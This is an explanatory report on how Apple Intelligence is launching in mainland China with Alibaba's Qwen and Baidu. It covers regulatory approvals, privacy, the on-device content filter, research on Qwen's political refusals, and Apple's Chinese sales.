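On 14 August 2026, six days after the Mac guide appeared, Reuters reported that Apple had trained a large language model specifically for China. Such models generate the text in services like ChatGPT and Qwen. Reuters' three unnamed sources said Apple had developed the model in partnership with Alibaba, which also supported its training. Neither company responded to requests for comment, according to The Standard, which carried the story.

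Reuters described the model as a departure from Apple's earlier plan to rely on models from Chinese partners, but the change may be smaller. If Bloomberg's 2025 report was right, Apple had planned all along to use some of its own models in China, and what was new in August was that it had trained one specifically for that market.

To train a model, developers run large amounts of data through it and adjust its internal numbers until its answers improve. Alibaba could have supported this work in several ways:

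- **Computers.** Alibaba runs a large cloud computing business and could have rented Apple the machines.
- **Data.** It could have supplied Chinese text, or examples of good answers to questions that Chinese users ask.
- **A starting point.** Alibaba lets other developers download and adapt many of its Qwen models. Apple could have taken one and trained it further.
- **Answers from Qwen.** Apple could have trained its own model to imitate Qwen's answers, a technique that developers call distillation.
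- **Staff.** Alibaba's engineers could have helped to test the model or adapt it to Chinese rules.

Nobody has reported which of these possibilities happened. PhoneArena's *Apple has trained its own AI model for the Chinese market* also found no details about the support.

If Alibaba only rented computers to Apple, Apple's model would contain nothing of Qwen, but if Apple started from a Qwen model, Alibaba's technology would be part of Apple's built-in features even when a phone sent nothing to Alibaba. The statement that Apple "trained" the model doesn't settle which happened, because developers use that word both for building a model from scratch and for adapting an existing one.

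Reuters also did not report how large the model was, whether it ran on phones or on servers, or which features used it. It acknowledged that the model's role alongside Chinese companies' models was unclear. By 3 November, the German technology site ComputerBase still had no further details about that role (Hüber, *Qwen-Chatbot*).

Apple probably did train such a model. Three people gave Reuters the same basic account, and they also expected Apple Intelligence to reach China within months through an iOS update, which is what Apple later announced. Constantin mentions the model as a fact but gives no new evidence, so her article shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The model would also fit her statement that the Chinese features run on Apple's own models. But no published evidence links it to any particular feature, such as rewriting an email.

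### What does Baidu do?

Baidu lost its place as Apple's main Chinese partner but remained in the project. In July 2026, an unnamed source told Reuters, in a report quoted by 9to5Mac, that Apple's service would use capabilities from both Baidu's and Alibaba's AI models. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) cited an earlier report that Alibaba was building the main system and Baidu was contributing on a smaller scale. According to BGR, the 2025 plan was for Baidu to handle Visual Intelligence and search.

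In the beta, Baidu's visible role is narrower. It is the default service for image searches in Visual Intelligence, while questions about a picture go to Qwen. Either Apple gave part of Visual Intelligence to Alibaba later, or the 2025 account was too simple.

The default search service is also weak evidence that Apple uses Baidu's language model, Ernie, because finding pictures that resemble a photo is a search task, and Apple can offer Baidu's image search without using Ernie anywhere else. The claim that Apple uses Baidu's AI models more widely still depends on one unnamed source and the screenshots from March, in which Apple's software identified itself as Ernie. Coverage of the October announcement named only Alibaba as a partner.

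The table shows the most likely division of work at launch. "High" marks entries that the companies have announced or testers have seen, and "medium" marks entries based on press reports and on how Apple's software works elsewhere.

| Feature | Likely supplier | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Siri: timers, settings and other simple tasks | Apple | High; testers saw Siri do these without Qwen |
| Siri: broader questions, and questions about photos and documents | Alibaba (Qwen) | High; both companies announced it |
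| Writing Tools: proofreading, rewriting and summaries | Apple | Medium; Constantin credits Apple's models, but which one is unknown |
| Writing Tools: composing new text or images | Alibaba (Qwen) | High; both companies announced it |
| Visual Intelligence: Ask | Alibaba (Qwen) | High; announced and tested |
| Visual Intelligence: Search | Baidu by default | High for image search; low for any use of Ernie |
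| Live Translation, Clean Up, Genmoji and notification summaries | Apple | Medium; one sentence in MacDailyNews credits Qwen |
| Any feature using the China-specific model | Apple, with Alibaba's support | Medium that the model exists; its role is unknown |

### Is Qwen the "backbone"?

Many headlines describe a larger role for Alibaba than the table shows. Euronews described the beta as an AI trial "powered by Alibaba", and China Daily called the whole package "Qwen-powered Apple AI" in its headline. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said Qwen would be "deeply integrated" into Apple's products.

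The strongest claim comes from Wang Xiaojie, an AI expert at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who told China's state news agency, Xinhua, that a leading global hardware maker was using a Chinese model as its "primary system-level AI backbone" in China for the first time. If he is right, Qwen is the main AI in the Chinese iPhone, and Apple's other features depend on it.

This is hard to reconcile with Qwen being optional, as Alibaba itself said in the same Xinhua article. A phone's owner could not normally leave its main AI system switched off. With Qwen off, Siri should still set timers, and Writing Tools should still proofread emails.

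Wang may have meant only that people can reach Qwen from Siri or a text box without opening Alibaba's app, which does make it "system-level" in a sense. Qwen is also the main outside AI service in the Chinese version. His description would be more accurate if Apple had built its China-specific model from Qwen, but he doesn't mention that model in the published remarks, and Xinhua doesn't indicate that he had inside knowledge.

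His claim that this is a first is also open to question, because Samsung had already used Baidu's Ernie in China. Whether Apple's arrangement is new depends on how strictly one reads "primary".

Constantin's account is therefore the better supported of the two. It matches what testers found, how Apple uses ChatGPT abroad, and Alibaba's description of Qwen as optional. It is weakest on the China-specific model, which Apple could call its own even if Alibaba had contributed much of what went into it.

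The claim that Alibaba's AI will power Siri is accurate for one part of what Siri does. When someone asks for a travel plan or a PDF summary and agrees to use Qwen, Alibaba's model writes the answer. Siri gave ifanr's tester no travel plan without Qwen, so a person who mostly asks Siri such questions would rely heavily on Alibaba, while someone who mainly sets alarms might never use Qwen.

The phrase "power Siri" is misleading as a description of the whole assistant, because Siri existed long before the partnership and still carries out commands without Qwen. It is more accurate to say that Siri in China can pass some questions to Alibaba's AI.

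### What do Chinese users miss without Siri AI?

Chinese users will have Qwen in the older Siri. The newer Siri AI can search a user's messages, emails and photos, according to Apple's *WWDC26* (2026). It can also answer questions about what is on the screen, look up current information on the web and carry out more actions inside apps. It has its own app, where users can return to earlier conversations.

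BestHub's *Apple’s WWDC26 Finale* describes an example from Apple's presentation in which Siri AI finds the time of a meeting in an email, adds the meeting to the calendar and starts navigation to the venue. Qwen could probably find the time if the user sent it the email, but it wouldn't replace Siri AI for this kind of task because the Qwen extension apparently doesn't operate other apps. The user would still have to create the calendar entry and open the map.

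Outside China, Siri AI also depends on another company's technology. According to BestHub, a little-known site, Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models and cloud computers. In a caption reproduced by MacDailyNews, Apple credits its own Apple Foundation Models, which run on users' devices and Apple's private servers. Both descriptions can be true if Apple built its newest models with Google's technology. In that case, models that Apple calls its own can include a large contribution from a partner. This is one more reason not to assume that Apple's model for China is free of Qwen.

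Gemini is unavailable in mainland China, so Apple would probably have to change the technology behind Siri AI before releasing it there. Apple itself has cited only regulatory requirements and has given no date.

Siri AI is also missing from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, a delay Apple (2026) blamed on regulators. Users there don't get the separate Siri app, an expanded version of Visual Intelligence or new writing tools, among other features. But they can use Siri AI on a Mac, and they still get the other new Apple Intelligence features, such as advanced photo editing. Apple has withheld all of these from mainland China for now.

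## What did Chinese regulators have to approve?

Two Chinese authorities had to clear Apple's AI features before iPhone users could get them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, had to accept the AI service. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones for use on Chinese networks, then had to update the permits for the iPhones that would offer it. The CAC announced its decision in July 2026, and the ministry's new permits became public in October.

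### What the 2023 rules require

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven Chinese central government bodies issued them, including the CAC and the industry ministry. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering the service to the public there.

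The rules make no exception for models that run on the user's device, so Apple would be offering a generative AI service even if an iPhone rewrote an email without contacting a server. The rules also cover companies that provide AI through a programming interface, which lets one company's software use another company's model. Apple and Alibaba could therefore both count as providers when Siri shows an answer from Qwen. The rules don't specify how two providers should divide the duties.

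Under the Interim Measures, a provider is responsible for its AI's output in the same way as a producer of online content. It must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out prohibited material, such as obscenity, false information, and calls to overturn the socialist system or split the country. If illegal content appears, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities.

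Before launch, developers must also train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and take steps against discrimination. Any existing model they build on must come from a lawful source too. Once the service is running, providers must sign agreements with registered users, protect what users type, label generated images and video, and handle complaints. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. The authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service.

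### Filing a model and registering a service

Providers must also pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase the rules don't define.

In practice, a generative AI product needs two filings, according to *Cybersecurity 2026*, by the lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026). One covers the algorithm and goes to the central CAC. The other covers the generative AI service and goes to the CAC's provincial office. The provincial office passes the second filing to the central CAC, which publishes a filing number for each service that passes, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*.

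Registration is a separate procedure for companies that build on another company's model. If a travel app gets its answers from a model that another company has already filed, the app's owner registers the app with a local office instead of filing a model. By 30 June 2025, the CAC had accepted 439 services for filing and local offices had registered 233 applications, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) recorded another 48 filed services and 46 registered applications in the first two months of 2026.

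English-language reports often call both procedures "registration", which makes Apple's case harder to follow. The procedure Apple completed in July 2026 looks like a full filing, because the national regulator announced it and the filing number has the same format as Qwen's. This fits the later Reuters report that Apple had trained its own model for China. If Apple had wanted only to pass Siri's questions to Qwen, it could presumably have used the simpler procedure, because Alibaba had already filed Qwen.

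### Does the law require a Chinese partner?

The Interim Measures do not require a foreign company such as Apple to work with a Chinese partner such as Alibaba or use a Chinese model. Article 20 lets the authorities take technical measures against services offered from outside mainland China that break the rules. Article 23 requires foreign investment in generative AI to comply with the laws on foreign investment, which could limit what a foreign-owned company may do.

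In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the Financial Times that foreign companies applying for approval faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with local groups. Using models that Chinese companies had already put through the process would be comparatively "simple and straightforward", according to the excerpt in 9to5Mac's *China tries to exert control over Apple Intelligence launch there*. Two people told the newspaper that Apple was then considering its own models for China while also talking to Chinese companies.

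The official's warning implies that a foreign company could apply alone, since the official would have had no process to describe if the law prohibited it. But many reports treated the advice as a legal rule. For instance, iDownloadBlog's *Apple testing iOS 18.6 with possible Apple Intelligence features tailored for China* (2025) blamed the delay on regulations that required a local AI provider. The technology writer William Gallagher, quoted in *Apple Intelligence to Launch in China* (2026), was more careful, writing that the approval requirements were complex enough that US firms "typically need to involve a local partner".

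Apple's filing partly supports the narrower reading. The applicant was an Apple subsidiary in Shanghai, apparently Apple Technology Development (Shanghai), which Apple set up in January 2025 with US$35 million in capital. Apple South Asia owns all of it, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple forms Shanghai data-processing venture* (2025). A foreign-owned company can therefore file an AI service under its own name. But Apple already had Alibaba and Baidu as partners, so its success doesn't show how an application without them would have fared.

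### Why did approval take so long?

Apple and Alibaba had submitted their jointly developed features by February 2025 and hoped to include them in a later iPhone update, according to MacTech's *Apple has officially partnered with Alibaba to bring Apple Intelligence features* (2025). The CAC took another 17 months to clear Apple's service.

In early June 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the applications had stalled at the CAC because of growing tension between China and the United States, which were then in a trade dispute. On 16 June Apple released the first test version of iOS 18.6. iDownloadBlog expected that update to bring the features to China, but it did not.

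The CAC has not confirmed the trade explanation, but it is plausible because Apple is one of the best-known US companies in China and the regulator had a lot of freedom over how quickly to handle the case. The Next Web's *Alibaba stock jumps 4% after Qwen is approved to run Apple Intelligence* instead attributed the delay to China's content-filtering requirements and security evaluation.

The CAC may have needed time to decide how to assess AI on phones in general, and its eventual decision gives this explanation some support. It cleared Apple on the same day as five Chinese phone makers, the first time it had cleared AI models made specifically for smartphones, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). If trade tension had been the only obstacle, Huawei or Xiaomi would probably have been cleared earlier. Trade tension could still have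 slowed Apple's application, but it is hard to say by how much without knowing when the other companies applied.

Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which look like the date 16 June 2025. If the application entered the system that day, it was moving forward in some form less than two weeks after the report that it had stalled, and the review then took more than a year. That would suggest the February 2025 submission was a step before the formal filing. This is a guess, because no published account explains the number.

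Apple was still going through the approval process in March 2026, when some Chinese iPhones briefly received Apple Intelligence features by accident, according to *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China* (Ma, 2026).

### What the July 2026 list allowed

Apple's service completed its filing on 8 July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026), and the CAC published the news a week later in a list of seven services. The other six came from Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and ZTE. Some reports list ZTE's service under its Nubia brand.

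This removed the largest obstacle to a launch, but Apple still had to replace Google's image search and make other changes for the local market, according to Wallstreetcn. It also needed the new phone permits. MacRumors noted that companies usually launch within a few months of this kind of approval. The first test version for developers followed a little under four months after the list.

Tim Cook was similarly cautious on Apple's next earnings call. InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that Apple was taking its first concrete steps towards launching specially adapted features in mainland China. The paraphrase includes no launch date.

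Some reports also read too much into the CAC's clearance. The filing was for Apple Intelligence, but Tolomia wrote that the decision had resolved the regulatory problem holding back Siri AI. John Gruber noted the same day, in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026), that the coverage left Siri AI's position unclear. Tolomia was almost certainly wrong, since Siri AI is not part of the December launch.

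The July list did not cover Macs either. All seven services were for smartphones, and ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* described Apple's as registered for iPhones. The confusion probably came from Alibaba's announcement that week, which described the companies' plans for devices Apple did not yet have permission to include. Clearance for tablets and laptops came only in November, three months after Apple posted and withdrew its Mac guide.

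### The October phone permits

On 14 October 2026 the industry ministry published updated records of its network access licences, which phone makers need for devices that connect to China's public telecom networks. The iPhone Duo's licence had been renewed on 29 September, and its record now included filing numbers for three AI systems, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026): Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's model for making images and video. InternetUA reported that the South China Morning Post had found the same additions for the iPhone 18 Pro and several earlier models.

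China Daily was probably mistaken in describing the three systems as newly filed. Qwen's filing number appears to contain a date in September 2023, and Tongyi Wanxiang's a date in October 2024. Their appearance on the iPhones' licences was new. The ministry seems to have recorded AI systems that the CAC had already accepted, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tested them again.

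The records also help show which models Apple plans to use. Tongyi Wanxiang has its own entry, so it may generate the images that users request from Qwen in Writing Tools. China Daily lists no Baidu model, although a Baidu representative told the South China Morning Post in July that the company was developing Apple Intelligence features with Apple. The omission fits Baidu's visible role in the beta, which is image search and would not obviously need a generative AI filing.

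Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai on 15 October that Apple Intelligence had received approval for China and that a test version would arrive later that month, but the test version came a few days late.

The table shows how far each step took Apple.

| Date | Step | What it allowed | What it did not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 2025 | Apple and Alibaba submitted features to the CAC | A review could begin | Any public release |
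| July 2026 | The CAC listed Apple Intelligence | Apple could prepare the service for iPhones | An immediate launch, or use on Macs and iPads |
| October 2026 | The ministry's updated iPhone permits became public | Three named AI systems on the iPhones covered | Use on Macs and iPads |
| November 2026 | The Shanghai regulator announced clearance for tablets and laptops | Apple could extend the service to those devices | Use on the Vision Pro |

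The Chinese government must also approve updates to the AI models after the launch, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). The Interim Measures require providers to update their filings when details change, but they do not specify which model changes require this. If the CAC wants to review even small improvements, the Chinese version could fall behind the one Apple sells elsewhere.

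### Is Apple the first foreign company to do this?

In August 2026 Reuters reported, in the version carried by The Standard, that the planned launch would make Apple the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer "a proprietary AI model in China". A proprietary model belongs to the company offering it. InternetUA repeated the claim with less certainty in October, writing that Apple may be the first.

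Apple was not the only foreign phone maker cleared that day. Samsung's Galaxy AI was on the same July list, according to MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026). The CAC had never before cleared AI models made specifically for phones, so Apple and Samsung were the first foreign companies in that category.

Reuters could still be right about the model. Samsung's filing may cover a service that depends on Chinese models, such as the Baidu model it was already using, in which case Apple would be the only one of the two with its own model. Published accounts of the list name the services and the companies behind them, but not who trained each model. Alibaba's undisclosed part in training Apple's model also complicates Reuters's claim.

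It is harder to check whether Apple is first among all foreign companies, including those that don't make phones. The regulator's list reportedly had no foreign developers in early 2024, but hundreds of services have been added since. Reuters did not explain how it ruled out an earlier foreign service among them, or why it did not count Samsung.

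## Who sees the data, and what will the Chinese version refuse to say?

Alibaba receives anything a user sends to Qwen. Requests that the iPhone handles by itself should not reach Alibaba, and Apple says it can't see the personal data in them either. Chinese iPhones will reportedly download a filter for Apple's own AI, so even these requests may be censored. Qwen also refuses some political questions, although nobody appears to have published a test of how it handles them inside Siri.

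### Requests that stay on the phone

Apple adapted its Foundation Models for users in mainland China, according to ifanr. These may include the China-specific model that Reuters described in August. Several features, including Clean Up and Live Translation, run entirely on the phone. Apple says it does not store or have access to the personal data they use.

If someone uses Clean Up to remove a stranger from a holiday photo, neither Apple nor Alibaba should get a copy through that feature. But the photo may still leave the phone through iCloud, Apple's online storage service, where many people back up their pictures. In mainland China, a local company called GCBD operates iCloud. IBTimes UK's *Apple Stores iCloud Data on China's Government Servers* reports that GCBD controls the servers, has full access to the data stored on them and receives requests for data in Apple's place. It adds that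 no evidence has emerged of the Chinese government using the digital keys to reach users' data. Apple has said it argued against applying these laws to iCloud, and that shutting the service down would have been worse for Chinese users' privacy.

TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reports that the beta text promising to keep Chinese users' requests on the phone also said Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate. Aggregate information is totals, not records of individual people. The article does not specify what Apple would count or who would receive the totals.

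The promise to keep requests on the phone probably doesn't cover everything a person asks Siri. Under Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the phone sends Apple its location with each request if the user has turned on Location Services for Siri. Apple may also log recordings and transcripts of requests from people who opt in to a programme for improving Siri, though it does not tie these to their Apple accounts. These are Apple's general terms, and the Chinese version could differ, but they suggest that Apple may see requests that Alibaba never receives.

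Outside China, requests too demanding for the phone go to Private Cloud Compute, where Apple says it cannot access the data. MacDailyNews writes that cloud requests in China go to local servers instead, but gives no source. If this means only requests to Qwen, it is unsurprising, since requests to ChatGPT also leave Apple's servers. It would matter more if a Chinese company were hosting Apple's own models. BGR described such a plan in 2025, with Apple's iCloud partner supporting the features that need a server. For the December launch, it is more likely that only Qwen requests go to local servers, because ifanr describes only Apple's models on the phone and Qwen in the cloud.

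### What does Alibaba receive?

Apple had apparently not published a privacy page for the Qwen extension by early December. The closest guide is its page for the ChatGPT extension. With that extension, OpenAI receives the user's request and any attached photo or document, along with the time zone, country, device type, language and the feature in use. Apple hides the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, but passes on a general location, partly so OpenAI can comply with the law. Apple collects limited information, such as the number of requests and their approximate size.

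If ChatGPT users don't sign in, OpenAI receives nothing tied to their Apple account and must not store the request or the answer unless the law requires it. Once they sign in, OpenAI may keep requests, attachments and session history. Qwen users in China must sign in, so they apparently have no equivalent of ChatGPT's signed-out protections.

Hiding a user's email address from Alibaba protects their privacy only a little. Alibaba still needs a way to recognise the account, so it could presumably connect a medical question on Monday with a lease sent on Friday. The lease may also contain the user's name and address.

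Alibaba almost certainly stores at least some requests, because people who sign in with a Qwen account can find their Siri history in the Qwen app. Published accounts of the launch do not make clear how long Alibaba keeps these requests or whether deleting a conversation from the app would remove every copy from its servers.

### What do the no-training promises cover?

The August guide barred Alibaba from using submitted material to train or improve its models, according to Baptista. On 31 October, Alibaba itself promised not to train models on users' requests or Qwen's responses, according to Ifeng's *阿里巴巴：千问将进入iPhone的Siri和写作工具，用户数据不用于训练* (2026).

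The October promise is clearer about Qwen's responses, which matters because a response can repeat much of a private document. A summary of a house inspection report, for example, may list every defect in the user's home. The August wording was broader in another way, because a ban on "improving" models could also stop staff from reading real requests to find weak answers. Apple withdrew that guide, so users should rely on the October wording until Apple publishes full terms.

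Chinese users appear better protected from having their data used for training than people who use ChatGPT while signed in, whose data OpenAI may train on. But Alibaba could keep its promise not to train on requests and still store them for years, or use them to choose which products to show someone on Taobao. It is also unclear whether the promise still applies when a user starts a conversation in Siri and continues it in the Qwen app.

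The commentator Wang Zhiyuan argued that Alibaba meant the promise for regulators as well as users. This is plausible because Chinese rules require AI providers to protect what people type, but he offered no evidence about Alibaba's motives. Users have no obvious way to check whether Alibaba keeps the promise.

### Could the Chinese authorities read a request?

If Alibaba still holds a user's request, the authorities could probably obtain it. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to police and state security bodies. It also requires them to keep network logs for at least six months, though these need not include the full text of a request. People who use Qwen in Alibaba's own app face the same risk.

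Encryption can't remove this risk, because Qwen needs a readable copy of a PDF to summarise it, whereas a storage company can hold a backup without being able to read it.

In *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China*, published on 9to5Mac, Lovejoy argued that Apple's usual privacy protections were unlikely to apply. He thought China probably insisted on local models so that the government could monitor their use, and he saw the required Qwen account as a significant clue. The account does matter, because it makes requests easier to link to one person, but requiring one is not evidence of government monitoring. The law also does not expressly require a Chinese model. Lovejoy compared Qwen with Siri AI, which isn't part of the December launch. ChatGPT is a better comparison, because its users also send their requests to an outside company.

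The table applies this to four ordinary requests. It assumes that Apple's general privacy terms also apply in China, which Apple has not confirmed for every feature.

| Request | What Apple could obtain | What a Chinese partner could obtain | What the authorities could seek from the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up removes a stranger from a photo | No personal data, according to Apple | Nothing from this feature | Nothing from this feature; possibly a copy in iCloud |
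| Siri sets a timer | Possibly the request and the phone's location | Nothing | Anything Apple keeps |
| Qwen summarises a PDF | Information about the request, such as its size | Alibaba gets the request, the PDF and an account identifier | Anything Alibaba keeps |
| Visual Intelligence searches for a similar picture | Unknown | Baidu presumably gets the picture | Anything Baidu keeps |

The last row has received little attention. Baidu, the default service behind the Search button, almost certainly has to receive the original picture to find matches online. Alibaba's no-training promise covers only Qwen, so it doesn't apply to pictures sent to Baidu.

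### The filter on the phone

According to the iOS 27 beta text, the phone would download the unnamed local company's "security mechanism" and update it automatically. MacDailyNews says the mechanism is meant to filter content, but neither MacDailyNews nor TechNode explains how it works.

It could be a small program that checks requests or draft answers against a list of banned subjects and blocks any that match. The program would not need to send anything to its maker. Antivirus software can work similarly, by checking files on a computer against a downloaded list of known viruses. An iPhone could therefore block a request while still keeping it private.

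Automatic updates would let the supplier change the filter without waiting for a new version of iOS. The phone might stop generating text about a protest within hours of its start. It isn't clear from published accounts whether Apple checks these updates or tells users what has changed.

Alibaba is the most likely supplier, since Bloomberg reported in 2025 that it would filter the output of Apple's models to meet government requirements. But that plan was 18 months old when the text appeared in the beta, and Apple could have chosen another company in the meantime.

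iDownloadBlog went further, calling the local partner a "de facto censorship engine" that could modify Apple's models at the government's request. That would be a bigger intervention than a filter. A filter blocks an answer, so the user may notice that something is missing. A modified model could give a different answer that looks complete. The beta text supports the existence of some separate mechanism, but not the claim that another company can rewrite Apple's models.

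It is also unclear how a filter that reports nothing would satisfy the Chinese rules. Providers must report illegal content to the authorities, which is difficult if they never see users' requests. The anonymous totals in the beta text might help if they included a count of blocked requests, but this is only a guess.

Apple and Alibaba have said much more about privacy than about filtering. Alibaba emphasises that users control when they use Qwen and what they share with it. In the published accounts of the October announcement, neither company explains which subjects are off limits or what users will see when the phone blocks an answer.

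### What have beta testers found?

The reports from November do not describe any refusals to answer political questions. DoNews mentioned that the Photos app sometimes crashed and that an iPhone 16 Pro became noticeably hot during the tests. Ifeng listed the new features and those still missing but did not mention blocked answers.

This is weak evidence that the filter is absent or lenient. The testers tried everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, rewriting a work message and requesting a custom emoji of a panda drinking an iced Americano. Chinese news sites also have to follow censorship rules, so they might not publish political questions that Siri refused to answer.

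A useful test would put the same sensitive questions to Siri with Qwen on and off, and then to the Qwen app. It would also need to include Writing Tools, since a user might ask Apple's built-in features to proofread political content they wrote themselves, such as a complaint about local officials. It is uncertain whether the filter would block that request.

### How does Qwen handle political questions?

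Researchers have tested Qwen and other Chinese models outside Apple's software. *Refusal Steering* (2025) includes two examples in which one version, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, refused to answer political questions. One question was what young Chinese people think of their country's political system. When the researchers modified the model to make it less likely to refuse, it gave a balanced answer to that question, so the original model seems to have had the knowledge to answer. Two examples don't show how often Qwen refuses such questions.

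*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) gives broader figures for models from Chinese developers as a group. The researchers systematically varied the requests, including whether each opposed the government and how likely it was to help people organise collective action. The Chinese models refused 42% of anti-government requests even when these were unlikely to help people organise.

Requests that could help people organise were refused more often, even when the proposed activity was lawful, nonviolent and supportive of the government. If Qwen follows the same pattern inside Siri, it might express support for a policy but refuse to help plan a rally for it.

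To check whether the models were confusing criticism with calls to action, the researchers ran a separate test in Chinese that asked them to classify the requests instead of answering them. The three models that completed this task correctly identified criticism with little potential for collective action 95.2% of the time, so confusion doesn't seem to explain the refusals. The 42% figure is an average for a group of models, not Qwen's own refusal rate.

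Counting refusals also misses censorship in the answers a model does give. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, found both "hard" censorship, where a model refuses to engage, and "soft" censorship, where it evades the question. *Refusal Steering* gives examples of Chinese models changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the government's position. Siri users could find this hard to spot, since an ordinary travel question in ifanr's test also got a short answer with little detail.

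None of these studies tested Apple's Chinese version, and their results may not apply to it. *Bilingual Bias* cites Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found important differences between models running in a developer's cloud and copies running elsewhere. Alibaba can add filters on its own servers that a downloaded copy of Qwen doesn't have. The Qwen that works with Siri could therefore be stricter than a version tested in a laboratory.

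Naseh and colleagues also studied DeepSeek's R1 and found that its censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers. If Apple trained its own China-specific model on Qwen's answers, that model might have learned some of Qwen's refusals, and turning Qwen off would not remove them. But nobody has reported that Apple did this, and a finding about R1 may not hold for Qwen.

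## What do Apple and Alibaba gain, and what do US critics object to?

Apple gains AI features that its Chinese rivals already offer, and Alibaba gains a place for Qwen inside Apple's software. The features are probably less important to Apple than many reports suggested, because its sales in China recovered strongly without them. US officials and members of Congress have objected that the deal could help a company with alleged ties to the Chinese military, but no US rule appears to prohibit the deal.

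### Did missing AI features cost Apple iPhone sales?

Press reports often cited missing AI features as one reason for Apple's weak sales in China. In October 2025, for example, Yicai's *Apple Predicts China Growth Return After Quarterly Decline* said Xiaomi and Huawei had gained ground partly because they had more success releasing AI features.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. According to Yicai, Apple's revenue in China fell for seven straight quarters before growing again in the quarter that ended in June 2025. The decline must have begun in mid-2023, about a year before Apple released Apple Intelligence anywhere. Huawei's recovery is a likelier cause of the early losses. Around the start of 2024, iPhone sales in China were down 24% from a year earlier, while Huawei's were up 64%, according to Dao Insights' *Apple sales break records with signs of a China rebound*.

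Apple's sales in China then recovered before the regulator had cleared its AI service. *Apple posts record quarter as Greater China sales rebound* (Song) reports that Apple's revenue in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, rose 38% to $25.53 billion in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, iPhone shipments in China rose 24.4% while the smartphone market shrank. MacRumors described Apple as the fastest-growing brand there, and ChannelNews reported that it had regained second place, behind Huawei.

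In the latest reported quarter, which ended on 26 September 2026, Apple's Greater China revenue rose 21% to $17.54 billion, below the $18.75 billion analysts had expected, according to TechNode's *Apple’s Greater China revenue rises 21% but misses expectations* (2026). Apple (2026) reported 12% growth for the whole company, so revenue grew faster in China than overall, even though customers in most other markets could already use Apple Intelligence. New phones explain little of the increase, since the quarter included only about a week of iPhone 18 sales, according to JRJ's *苹果新CEO首份财报* (2026).

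Sales of the iPhone 18 Pro models in their first three weeks also rose 29% in China from the previous year's launch, while falling 4% in the United States, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported by MacRumors. Some Chinese buyers may have expected the AI features to arrive soon because the regulator had cleared them in July, but that can't explain the growth in the second quarter, which came before the clearance.

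Apple could grow in China without AI, though it might have grown faster with it. Dao Insights lists government trade-in subsidies as one cause of the recovery, and these could have hidden sales that Apple lost for other reasons. Capital Brief also reports that when Greater China revenue fell 3.6% in the September quarter of 2025, Tim Cook mainly blamed the late Chinese launch of the iPhone Air.

### Macs and the competition

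Apple's position in the Chinese computer market looks weaker. Mac shipments in mainland China fell 9% in the first quarter of 2026, to about 800,000, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Baptista's report on the August guide. Apple had 9% of the PC market, compared with 31% for Lenovo and 16% for Huawei.

A 9% fall means that Apple shipped roughly 80,000 fewer Macs than a year earlier. Omdia's figures don't show why, and one quarter isn't enough to establish a trend. Apple's worldwide Mac revenue rose 23.7% in the September quarter, according to Xinhua's *Apple reports revenue, net income growth in Q4* (2026), but that figure covers a later period and measures revenue rather than shipments. Because it is worldwide, it also can't show whether Chinese demand has recovered.

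Chinese rivals have made AI a central part of their sales pitch:

- Lenovo has built its strategy for AI PCs around Tianxi, a personal AI agent.
- Huawei is adding AI functions across the products that use HarmonyOS, its own operating system.
- Xiaomi and Oppo, like Huawei, already have generative AI features on their phones.

Qwen would help Apple close part of this gap. Baptista called it a "locally compliant route" to better document, image and writing features, and noted that Apple would keep control of the Mac's interface. That control is valuable because customers would still use Siri and Writing Tools even when Alibaba's model wrote the answer, and Apple could later change suppliers without asking people to learn a new assistant.

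But the Mac is a much smaller business than the iPhone. In the September quarter, Apple earned $10.79 billion from Macs worldwide and $57.58 billion from iPhones. Even a large increase in Chinese Mac sales would therefore matter less to Apple than a modest increase in iPhone sales.

Alibaba might also help Apple sell phones. Arete Research analyst Richard Kramer pointed out that Alibaba is a major online retailer that could market iPhones. His comment appeared in a May 2025 article by The New York Times (2025), also published as ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI* (2025). Apple's share of Chinese smartphone sales fell from 19% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. Neither company has announced such a sales arrangement.

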